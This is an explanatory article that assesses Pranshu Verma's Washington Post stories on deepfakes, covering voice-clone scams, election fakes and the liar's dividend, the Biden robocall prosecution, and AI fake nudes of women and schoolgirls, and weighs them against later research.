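# Pranshu Verma's Washington Post reporting on deepfakes in elections and nonconsensual imagery

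## Who is Pranshu Verma, and what did he report about deepfakes?

Pranshu Verma is a journalist who covered technology for The Washington Post from March 2022 to May 2025. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote stories, alone or with colleagues, about deepfakes, which are images, video or audio clips made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Most of the stories were about fakes of politicians around elections or fake sexual images of women and teenage girls. During those years, the tools for making deepfakes moved from specialist software to ordinary websites and phone apps.

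### Career

Verma moved from India to Delaware with his family, earned a finance degree in 2009 and worked for the Philadelphia mayor's office before completing a master's in journalism at Columbia University in 2019. These details come from the Post's hiring announcement, which Chris Roush reprinted on the trade site Talking Biz News. *Washington Posts hires Verma to cover innovations* (Roush, 2022) gives his first day as 14 March 2022. Before joining the Post, he held fellowships at The Philadelphia Inquirer and The New York Times and covered start-ups for The Boston Globe, which he joined in 2021. He became the Post's New Delhi bureau chief in May 2025, responsible for India and four neighbouring countries, according to NDTV's *Who Is Pranshu Verma*. NDTV also calls him a finalist for the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, but the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* entry, for an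 investigation of the Indian government's allies and their use of social media, credits the Post's staff as a whole.

On 4 February 2026 the Post laid him off, along with nearly 300 of its roughly 800 editorial staff, as Usmani reported in *What the ‘murder’ of Washington Post means for India*. On 19 August, Roush (2026) reported in *Washington Post taps Verma to cover defense tech* that the paper had named him to cover defence technology, a job it had advertised publicly in *Defense Technology Reporter*. Roush doesn't mention the layoff and describes Verma as bureau chief for the past year, but the two reports are compatible because the union contract keeps laid-off staff on a rehiring list for a year. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Post Tries to Regroup* (2026) found that by late April the paper had rehired at least three people full-time and offered fifteen others a temporary return.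 Awful Announcing, a sports media site, reported that another reporter, Tashan Reed, got his old beat back after five months. Verma appears to be another laid-off reporter whom the Post rehired, though it is unclear by which route he returned.

### The terms, and how the fakes are made

A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling a real clip. Cheap fakes are much more common than deepfakes, at least in politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* cites a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which cheap fakes about the 2024 US election outnumbered AI-generated items seven to one. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than twenty to one.

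A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. These fakes are one form of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a person, real or fake, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The term also covers real private photographs that a former partner posts online.

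All of the AI methods depend on examples. A developer turns pictures or recordings into numbers, and a program adjusts itself over many rounds until it learns their patterns. Detection tools use this process to estimate whether AI made or altered a piece of media. Michigan Public (2024) described how researchers give a computer real and fake audio, and it finds differences that people cannot hear. A generator learns from similar material but produces new examples instead of sorting existing ones.

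The face swaps that gave deepfakes their name in 2017 used a neural network trained on many pictures of two people. One part of the network learned to reduce either person's face to a compact description of pose, expression and lighting. Two other parts each learned to rebuild one person's face from that description. To make a swap, the network reduces a frame of the first person to a description, then rebuilds the face with the part trained on the second person. The second person then appears to smile or speak as the first one did.

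Most newer image generators instead learn to remove random noise that the developer has added to millions of captioned pictures. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a written description, or redraw part of an existing photograph so that the new part matches the rest. In a fake nude, the face is real, but the model generates the body based on pictures of other people, so the image doesn't show what the target's body looks like.

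A voice-cloning model does most of its learning before it receives any audio of the victim. It trains on recordings of many speakers and learns both how speech works in general and how to represent the differences between speakers, such as pitch, timbre and accent, as a fairly short list of numbers. To copy a new voice, it needs only enough audio to estimate that list.

By 2023, companies had already paid to develop tools that people could use to make deepfakes. Early face swaps had required many pictures of the target, a powerful graphics card and patience. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a general image generator that anyone could download and modify, and in early 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Verma in March 2023 that cloning a voice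 had recently needed a lot of audio, but that 30 seconds from a social media post was now enough. Tom's Guide's *Scammers said they kidnapped my husband* later put the requirement at a few seconds. The New Orleans magician who made the fake Joe Biden robocall of January 2024 said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

Deepfakes in 2024 still had flaws, and a viewer could often catch one by counting the fingers, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Verma's descriptions of how fakes looked and sounded date from that period, so they are not a reliable guide to spotting one now.

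### The stories in order

- March 2023, *They thought loved ones were calling for help. It was an AI scam*, by Verma: callers who sounded like relatives in trouble, apparently with the help of voice clones, took money from frightened families.
- November 2023, *AI fake nudes are booming. It's ruining real teens' lives*, by Verma: cheap AI tools had brought a surge in fake nude images, with teenage girls among the targets.
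- December 2023, *The rise of AI fake news is creating a "misinformation superspreader"*, by Verma: hundreds of websites were publishing machine-written articles that readers could mistake for ordinary journalism.
- January 2024, *AI is destabilizing "the concept of truth itself" in 2024 election*, by Verma and Gerrit De Vynck: public figures had begun to wave away genuine recordings as AI fakes.
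- March 2024, *AI hustlers stole women's faces to put in ads. The law can't help them*, by Nitasha Tiku and Verma: advertisers had used women's faces, without permission, to sell products the women had never endorsed.
- April 2024, *AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them*, by Verma and Cat Zakrzewski: fakes of politicians were circulating in election campaigns in several countries.
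- May 2024, *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real*, by Verma: supporters of Islamic State were using AI-generated presenters to deliver propaganda as television news.
- August 2024, *See why AI detection tools can fail to catch election deepfakes*, by the Post: simple editing tricks could fool many of the tools that companies sold as a defence.
- November 2024, *AI didn't sway the election, but it deepened the partisan divide*, by the Post: AI fakes had hardened existing beliefs in the US presidential race without changing its result.

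The last two are credited to the newspaper because Verma's part in them is unconfirmed. LeadingAge Ohio's *See Why AI Detection Tools Can Fail to Catch Election Deepfakes* (2024), in which the trade association directs readers to the August story, names no reporter. AIPlainandSimple's *AI deepened the divide of polarized voters* (2024), which summarises the November story from a reprint in Japan News, doesn't name one either.

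All nine stories involve fabrication that had become cheap enough for almost anyone to try, but not all of them are about deepfakes in the strict sense. A machine-written article shows nobody, and a synthetic newsreader need not resemble any real person.

### How the stories work, and three of them in detail

Verma tends to open these pieces with a person whom a fake has harmed, or with someone who makes fakes. He then gives a count from an outside body, the judgement of academics or other specialists, and finally the gap in law or company policy that leaves the victim without help. This is a sensible structure for a news story about a new problem, but it combines evidence that varies considerably in strength.

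In the phone-scam story, Ruth Card, 73, of Regina, Saskatchewan, took a call from a man who sounded just like her grandson Brandon and said he was in jail and needed bail. Card and her husband withdrew 3,000 Canadian dollars, the daily limit, and went to a second branch for more. The manager there took them aside and told them that another customer had received a similar call and learned that the voice was fake. The parents of another man, Benjamin Perkin, lost 21,000 Canadian dollars. A supposed lawyer told them that their son had killed an American diplomat in a car accident, put a voice like Perkin's on the line, and got them to send the money through a bitcoin terminal. Perkin did not know where the callers had found a sample of his voice, though he had posted videos about snowmobiling on YouTube.

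Verma used figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to show the scale of impostor scams. The agency received more than 36,000 reports in 2022 of swindlers posing as friends or family. Over 5,100 of those cases happened by phone, with losses above $11 million. Verma also cited Farid on the technology, and reported that police struggle to trace calls and payments across borders and that courts have little precedent for holding the makers of voice tools responsible.

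The commission's figures cover every impostor call of this type, with or without AI, so they don't show how many callers used a cloned voice, as the families believed theirs had. Fraudsters had been posing as grandchildren in trouble for years before the technology existed, relying on bad phone lines and panic. In the individual cases, the main evidence for cloning is that a close relative recognised the voice, which carries some weight, but a frightened person can mistake a stranger's sobbing for a grandson's. Verma showed that the method was feasible and that victims believed it had been used on them, but his evidence was not enough to establish how common it was in early 2023.

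Later cases are similar. The Standard's *20 minutes of terror* describes a Buffalo woman named Benz who heard what seemed to be her son crying for help, then learned he was safe when he sent a selfie from the football game he was watching. In WSLS's *AI voice cloning scams on the rise* (2026), a mother named Del Mastro wired about $5,000 after hearing an apology in her daughter's voice. The advice in 2026 is to contact the relative another way and to agree on a family code word beforehand. These accounts also depend on what a parent heard, but cloning is now so easy that there is less doubt than in 2023 that any single call used it.

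For the story on fake news sites, Verma relied on NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news websites. Its list of AI-generated sites had grown from 49 in May 2023 to more than 600 by December. In one example, an article claimed that a psychiatrist who had treated Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had died and left a note implicating Netanyahu. The psychiatrist seems never to have existed, but an Iranian television programme repeated the claim, and it spread on several social networks in Arabic, English and Indonesian.

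NewsGuard counts a site if a substantial part of its content comes from AI, it publishes with little human oversight, an ordinary reader could think human journalists produced the work, and it does not clearly disclose its use of AI. None of these conditions requires an article to be false. Many such sites exist to earn advertising money from bland text on any subject that people search for, so the count does not fully support Verma's description of the sites as hosts of "AI-created false articles". The count also does not measure how many people read the sites. The Netanyahu article did damage because a broadcaster and social media users passed it on, and they could have done the same with a story made up by a person.

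The Islamic State story rests on narrower evidence and makes a narrower claim. The SITE Intelligence Group, a private organisation that monitors extremists online, had found a programme called *News Harvest*, which Islamic State supporters began in March 2024. AI-generated anchors read near-weekly bulletins on Islamic State's operations, including one within days of its attack on a concert hall near Moscow. With AI, a small band of sympathisers could now produce something like a news channel without a studio or a presenter whom the police might identify. Rita Katz, SITE's co-founder and an experienced observer, called AI a "game changer" for Islamic State, but that is her opinion. SITE found that the broadcasts existed, which does not show how many people watched them or whether anyone joined Islamic State because of them.

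When Verma's stories are repeated or cited, readers can easily mistake other people's words for his findings. The phrase "misinformation superspreader" in the December 2023 headline comes from Jack Brewster, then an editor at NewsGuard, and newspaper editors usually write the headlines. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, lists the words "elections get screwed up" among early predictions of disaster and attaches the names of Verma and Zakrzewski, as citation style requires. A reader of the essay alone could not tell whether the reporters made the prediction or quoted somebody who did.

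Many of Verma's original articles are behind the Post's paywall, so people often read them as excerpts, summaries or reprints. LeadingAge Ohio gives three opening paragraphs and a link. AIPlainandSimple's summary of the November 2024 story contains an editor's note questioning a point about the social network X. Newspapers often shorten the agency or syndicated copy they reprint, so a caveat missing from a reprint may well have been in the Post's article.

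## What did his election stories report, and did the harm they warned of occur?

Verma's election stories reported warnings that deepfakes would deceive voters and that politicians would dismiss genuine evidence against them as deepfakes. Researchers later found far fewer deceptive deepfakes in the 2024 elections than many experts had feared, and no good evidence that any of them changed a national result. Few researchers have measured how the fakes affected people's trust in real recordings, so that effect is harder to judge.

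### January 2024: a fake Biden and some disputed recordings

Verma and De Vynck's story appeared just before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Voters there had received a robocall in which a voice clone of President Joe Biden told them to save their vote for November. Most of the story was about the opposite problem, people dismissing real recordings as AI fakes. In December 2023, Donald Trump had complained that the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives, had used AI in an advertisement to make him look bad. The advertisement was a montage of his gaffes, and PolitiFact found that the clips were real.

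The other disputes were less clear. In Taiwan, a grainy video seemed to show a ruling-party politician entering a hotel with a woman, and some commentators and politicians called it AI-generated. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a politician seemed to accuse his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion in a 26-second recording, which he said was machine-generated. In Baltimore County, Maryland, a high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in a recording that his union said was fake.

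The union was right. In April 2024 police arrested the school's athletic director and accused him of making the recording with AI. In 2025 he accepted a conviction and a four-month jail sentence without admitting guilt. In Tamil Nadu, specialists who tested two leaked clips for the news site Rest of World judged the second authentic but could not agree on the first. Verma and De Vynck did not resolve the Taiwan case. Trump's denial was false but the principal's was true, so a reader can't assume that anyone who blames AI is lying.

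### How the liar's dividend works, and whether it pays

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. For example, the subject of a real and damaging recording can say that AI made it. Most people can't examine the file, and a forensic check takes time and may be inconclusive, so they judge the denial by how common they think such fakes are and how much they like the speaker. A voter who comes to think that one in three leaked recordings is fake, rather than one in a hundred, has more reason to believe the denial, although nothing about the recording has changed. News coverage of deepfakes, including Verma's, can therefore make such denials more plausible.

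Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some saw no reply from the politician, while others saw an invented statement calling the story fake. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

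Both statements raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal. The appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21, which are moderate effects for a single message. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

Video was much harder to deny. In three of four tests, calling it a deepfake did not significantly raise support. The exception was a test in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, in which attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

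These results support only part of the January story. The Lincoln Project advertisement was a video, and the researchers did not test audio alone, which was the format in Tamil Nadu and Baltimore County. Calling a scandal fake also did no significantly better than a plain denial, so some of the dividend may come from denial itself. But the last experiment took place before most people had used an AI image or voice generator, and a claim that a video is fake may be more believable now. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay accept in *Don't Panic Yet* that the risk is real, but note that nobody has shown the excuse working widely in actual politics.

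### April 2024: what Indian campaigns wanted

Verma and Zakrzewski opened their April story for The Washington Post with Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a 31-year-old from Pushkar in Rajasthan who makes AI videos for advertisers and Indian political parties. As India began to vote, Jadoun said hundreds of politicians had asked for his services, and more than half wanted something unethical. Some asked for fake audio of a rival making a gaffe, or for a rival's face on a pornographic image. Others wanted deliberately poor fakes of their own candidate to release so that voters would doubt any damaging real video that came out later, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

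Jadoun said he refused work meant to deceive or defame, but expected plenty of others to accept it. He was well placed to know what campaigns wanted, but he also had a commercial interest in appearing to be in demand. His is only one supplier's account, and the requests he turned down don't show how many such fakes reached voters. The reporters acknowledged that nobody knew how many deepfakes of politicians existed.

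Their best-documented foreign case was in Taiwan. Microsoft reported that on election day in January 2024, a group affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party posted fake audio of Terry Gou, owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Gou had dropped out of the presidential race, and the audio made it sound as if he were endorsing another candidate. YouTube removed it. Taiwan elected Lai Ching-te, whom the Chinese leadership opposed, and Verma and Zakrzewski wrote that this showed the limits of the operation.

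In Moldova, deepfake videos showed the pro-Western president, Maia Sandu, resigning and urging people to back a pro-Putin party in local elections. In South Africa, an altered video showed the rapper Eminem endorsing an opposition party. The reporters gave no figures for how many people saw or believed these videos. They also described a fake bikini photograph of a Bangladeshi politician, Rumeen Farhana, as an example of how such material is mostly aimed at women.

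### The robocall in court

The April story described the Biden robocall as "a stunt intended to draw awareness to the problems with the medium". The reporters should have attributed this explanation to Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had ordered the robocall, and there were reasons to doubt it. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, although Phillips's campaign denied any involvement and Kramer said he acted alone. Ramer and Swenson reported in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges* (2024) that the calls appeared to come from the mobile phone of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run Biden's write-in campaign. Kramer had no obvious need to use her number if he only wanted to show what AI could do.

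Kramer admitted paying the New Orleans magician $150 for the recording, which went to thousands of voters two days before the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million in September 2024. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) is based on the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law against deceptive use of phone numbers, so Kramer could have received the same fine for using a human impersonator. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

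In the criminal case, prosecutors first brought 26 charges against Kramer in four counties. Twenty-two of them, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate, went to a single trial in Belknap County, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025.

Kramer's defence depended on the unusual status of that primary. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar, and Biden was not on the ballot. According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll, so the voter suppression law did not apply. His lawyers added that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. The verdict is a poor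 guide to how a jury would judge the same call in an ordinary election.

Kramer then lost a civil case because he did not appear in court. The League of Women Voters, a voting rights organisation, and three voters had sued him, and on 21 November 2025 a federal judge awarded each voter $7,500 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. The companies sued alongside him settled, according to Free Speech For People, which gave the plaintiffs legal help. Kramer told reporters that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC (Insurance Journal, 2025).

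Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Nobody has shown how many people, if any, stayed home because of the call.

### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviewed all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive. Most of the campaign uses in this half were open attempts to improve a candidate's own material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that the same deception would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. A competent impersonator, for instance, could have read the robocall's script.

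The title of their essay refers to "78 election deepfakes", but the database also includes other items, such as wrong answers from chatbots. The cost estimate covers one item at a time, so it leaves out what a campaign might gain from making hundreds of versions in an afternoon.

A larger count came from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that studies threats to public information. It found 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, with 30 each in India and the United States. The panel could not identify the source of 46% of the incidents and traced 20% to foreign actors. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a paper from the civil society alliance CIVICUS, wrongly presents all 215 as deepfake disinformation. The count includes beneficial uses, which made up 38% of the incidents involving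 parties and candidates.

Cheap fakes far outnumbered deepfakes in the US and Bangladesh, which suggests that people who wanted to mislead voters rarely needed AI. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. These figures include only items that somebody noticed and chose to check, and they count each fake once, no matter how many people saw it.

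Experiments test deception more directly. In autumn 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed a news feed to a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Some participants' feeds included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The deepfake video fooled people, but no more often than text did. A more realistic video than those made in 2020 might deceive more people, though the result for text suggests that realism was not what persuaded participants.

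In a second test, the same participants tried to tell real clips from fakes, and party loyalty affected their judgement of the real ones most. Half of Republicans recognised a recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president as real, compared with 20% of Democrats. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

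### The Post's verdict in November 2024

After the US election, the Post concluded that AI had not swayed the result but had deepened the partisan divide. It relied partly on an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In a random sample of 300 posts, users were wrong 52% of the time about whether content was AI-generated. Many suspected the other side of using AI to manipulate the public. Isabelle Frances-Wright, who co-wrote the analysis, told the Post that the real crisis was now "when content is true". According to ISD (2024), platforms also failed to label or remove fakes that fact-checkers had already debunked.

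Most later research agrees with the first half of the Post's conclusion, but the second half, though plausible, has weaker support. People who post about suspected fakes are not typical voters, and a sample from one campaign has no earlier point for comparison, so it can't show that Americans grew further apart. People in the sample did use AI as a reason to distrust opponents whom they probably distrusted already. Daniel Schiff reached a similar view from a separate database of political deepfakes, and told PolitiFact that the deepfakes had helped "stir partisan animus".

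### Were the warnings exaggerated?

*Don't Panic Yet* credits the words "elections get screwed up" to Verma and Zakrzewski, but the April story was quoting Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota. "Let's not stand on the sidelines while our elections get screwed up," she told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Klobuchar was sponsoring a bill to ban deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates, and she was arguing for a law rather than making a forecast.

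The critics still have a point about the story as a whole. Verma and Zakrzewski chose the quotation, and they quoted no researcher who doubted the danger, although Simon, Altay and a colleague had published such doubts in 2023. The reporters themselves wrote of the need to "stave off AI-induced election chaos" and said that official warnings were becoming reality across the world.

The headline, *AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them*, went further than the text. Jadoun had said only that it was "very difficult" to stop unethical deepfakes, and the article describes YouTube taking one down. The article also gives the result of the vote in only one case, Taiwan, where the fake failed.

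The lack of evidence also does not prove that nothing happened. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) report in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that their team at New York University tried to build a full archive of AI use in US campaigns and ended up with 71 examples. Political consultants sent in very few. Google and Meta labeled some advertisements as digitally created but left the label out of the data that researchers can search, so assistants had to look through the advertisements by hand. Brennen and colleagues conclude that declaring 2024 free of AI's influence is as hasty as predicting catastrophe was.

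They are right about the data, but a large effect on votes would still be surprising. Simon and Altay point to a review of 40 field experiments in which ordinary campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans chose in general elections. If professional campaigns struggle to change votes, a fake clip that someone sees once probably won't change many either. This argument does not cover damaged reputations or voters who stop believing real footage, and there are still very few measurements of those harms.

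### The 2026 midterms

In 2024 American campaigns mostly avoided AI, partly because they feared that voters would object. By the midterms of 3 November 2026 they had largely lost that fear. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) reported in early October that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. Later that month the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave the final figure and found that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Spending had risen more than 3,000-fold since the 2024 cycle, and closer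 tracking may explain only a little of that increase.

These sums cover AI-generated advertisements of every kind, so they don't show how much campaigns spent on deepfakes. Some of the advertisements certainly were deepfakes, including one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appeared to read out his old social media posts. Talarico never recorded those readings, and the label "AI Generated" was in tiny letters in a corner, as The American Prospect noted. Anyone could have made similar material. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots would still produce fake election images weeks before the vote (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still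 Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The election results make it unlikely that AI ads gave Republicans a large advantage. They don't rule out a small one, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterms and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the ads. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still listed the effectiveness of AI in campaigns as an open question.

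There is even less evidence about whether the fakes made voters doubt what was real, a danger experts raised in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026). The known examples are individual cases, and not all concern candidates. Earlier in 2026, people dismissed genuine videos of Alex Pretti as fake. The videos showed him confronting immigration officers in Minneapolis days before he died in a second encounter with officers.

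## What did he report about fake nude images, and how has the problem changed?

In November 2023, Verma reported that people were using cheap AI tools to make fake nudes of ordinary women and girls as well as celebrities. Later evidence supports this main point, though some of his figures were less well supported than the cases he described. The story covered harm that had already happened, while his election stories were largely about harm that might come. Since then, the problem has spread from specialist apps and websites to X, a major social network, where users got the built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in publicly posted images.

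### Gabi Belle and the girls in Spain

YouTuber Gabi Belle learned that a nude photo of her was circulating online, although she had never posed for one. When she asked a colleague to help her remove it, he told her there were nearly 100 such fakes, mostly on websites for AI-made pornography.

Verma's second case was in southern Spain, where a 14-year-old girl showed her mother a fake nude of herself. Local boys had taken clothed photographs from several girls' social media profiles and put them through a nudify app.

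A court later found that 15 boys in the town of Almendralejo had made fake nude images of 20 girls aged 11 to 15, according to the legal scholar Sánchez Benítez (2025), who analyses the judgment in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* The boys used at least two tools, which they found through links on Telegram, and shared the images in two WhatsApp groups. The images were so realistic that one girl reportedly swore to her parents that she had done nothing.

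On 20 June 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz found the boys responsible for 20 counts of distributing child pornography and 20 of degrading treatment. Spanish law counts a realistic fake of a child as child pornography, so it didn't matter that the naked bodies were not the girls' own. The judge gave each boy a year's supervised release, with lessons on sex, technology and equality, and returned their phones with the contents wiped. The judgment includes no damages.

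Spain's data protection agency later fined one of the boys €2,000 for misusing personal data. His family paid €1,200 after a discount for admitting the facts, as Ara reported in *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025). Sánchez Benítez suspects that the fine punished the boy twice for the same act.

### What Genevieve Oh counted

Verma took his evidence of a boom from Genevieve Oh, an analyst who tracks deepfakes. She gave him three sets of figures:

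- On the ten leading websites for AI-made pornographic pictures, the number of fake nudes had risen by 290% since 2018, which is nearly a fourfold increase.
- Users had uploaded 415,000 pictures to those ten sites in 2023, and the pictures had drawn nearly 90 million views.
- Users had added 143,000 videos to 40 video sites in 2023. Fake videos had received 4.2 billion views in total.

These are counts of files and views, not victims. One actress may appear in thousands of files, and the same picture may be on several sites. Because Oh chose sites that were popular in 2023, the sample would miss sites that had shrunk or closed since 2018, which may exaggerate the growth. The 90 million views average about 217 per picture, but a picture seen by only a few people can still hurt someone if they are her classmates.

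The largest gap in Oh's figures is private sharing. The Spanish boys used WhatsApp, so their images would not have been counted unless somebody had also uploaded them to one of the sites she studied. Other images never leave the app that made them. In April 2025 a researcher found 93,485 AI-generated images in the unsecured storage of a single South Korean nudify app, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake sextortion forces schools to remove student photos from websites*. Oh's figures are good evidence that a large public trade existed, but they don't measure how common the problem was in schools.

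### The 96% figure and the FBI's numbers

Verma also cited a 2019 study by Sensity, then called Deeptrace, for the claim that 96% of deepfake images were pornographic and 99% of those targeted women. But that study, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), counted videos, not images. It found 14,678 in June and July 2019, of which 14,056 were pornographic. All the people in the pornographic videos it analysed were women. The 99% is the share of those women who worked in entertainment. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team had found no pornographic deepfake videos of men (*World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*).

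The difference between 99% and 100% is trivial, but it matters whether the figure covers videos or images, because the 2023 boom was partly in still pictures and the study can't show what share of those was pornographic.

It is also poor evidence about private individuals. Ajder and colleagues identified the women by looking up names from the video titles in Wikidata, a public database. A schoolgirl would probably not have been listed there, so the method was bound to find mostly celebrities.

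Verma was more careful with the FBI's figures on sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or sends more. The FBI told the Post of more than 26,800 victims by September 2023, up 149% since 2019, but Verma wrote that the share of cases involving AI was unknown. Many sextortion cases start with real pictures that the victim was tricked into sending. Malwarebytes later reported that children were receiving fake nudes of themselves from strangers who had never contacted them. One 15-year-old girl's fake nudes were made from her Instagram photographs. It is still unclear how often criminals use this method.

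### Where the tools came from

Many companies' image generators blocked sexual content in 2023, but Stable Diffusion was openly released, so outside developers could adapt it for nudify apps. Oh told Verma that the apps then paid users for referrals, which gave users a reason to advertise them on social media.

Such apps had existed since at least June 2019, when an anonymous team released DeepNude. It took 30 seconds to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, and removing the large watermark cost $50. Ajder and colleagues reported that its makers had trained it only on pictures of women, so it did not work on men. Critical press coverage brought so many visitors that the website crashed, and the makers withdrew the app within days. By then other people had copies, and new services were soon selling fakes for as little as $1 a photograph.

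By 2025 the trade was far larger. *Digital Exploitation* (He and Billen, 2025) cites an estimate by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, that more than 100 nudify sites had millions of visitors each month. *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers*, published by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that Meta was still running advertisements in 2026 for a nudify tool that Indicator had flagged several times.

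### Stolen faces and a fake bikini photograph

Verma and Nitasha Tiku's March 2024 Washington Post story, *AI hustlers stole women’s faces to put in ads*, opened with Michel Janse, a 27-year-old who posts about travel, home decor and her Christian faith. She was on her honeymoon when followers warned her about a YouTube commercial that used her likeness to sell erectile dysfunction supplements. The deepfake showed her in her own bedroom, so the setting looked authentic to anyone who knew her videos.

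The commercial humiliated her, though it was not nonconsensual intimate imagery, and its makers could use it to cheat customers who trusted her. To make it, they needed only the kind of video she published for a living.

Rumeen Farhana, an opposition politician in Bangladesh, had faced sexual harassment online for years before a deepfake photograph of her in a bikini appeared in 2023. She did not know who had made it. The Washington Post reported in April 2024 that many voters in the conservative, mostly Muslim country assumed it was real, and that strangers posted harassing comments. The reporters gave no poll or count of how many voters believed it.

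Farhana thought that such attacks might keep women out of politics. That fear is reasonable, but one woman's experience can't show how many others decided not to stand. Her case does show that a fake can do damage without being nude, since a picture that would be unremarkable in one country can be a serious smear in another.

### Fake nudes in schools since 2023

In April 2026, WIRED and Indicator published a count of publicly reported cases of fake nude images in schools. They found 88 cases in 28 countries since 2023, affecting more than 640 children. In nearly all of them, teenage boys had allegedly made the images, often from girls' social media photographs, according to WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought*. In Pennsylvania, two students admitted making images and videos of 60 girls and received 60 hours of community service.

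The Spanish case that Verma reported was therefore an early example of what has happened in many other places. The total is certainly too low, because most of the sources were in English, many articles did not give the number of victims, and schools often deal with incidents privately. The collection also can't show how fast the problem grew, because journalists became more likely to report such cases after 2023.

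Surveys can find victims who haven't appeared in news reports, but their results vary widely. UNICEF estimated that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims of sexual deepfakes in one year. In Spain, one in five young people surveyed by Save the Children said someone had made a fake nude of them. In a 2025 study by Thorn, an American child protection group, 6% of respondents said they had been victims.

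The trend in the US is also unclear. The Center for Democracy and Technology found that 15% of students in 2024 and 12% of high school students in 2025 had heard of sexual deepfakes linked to their school. Stanford researchers wrote in 2025 that the problem did not yet seem to have overwhelmed schools, according to Stanford's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?*

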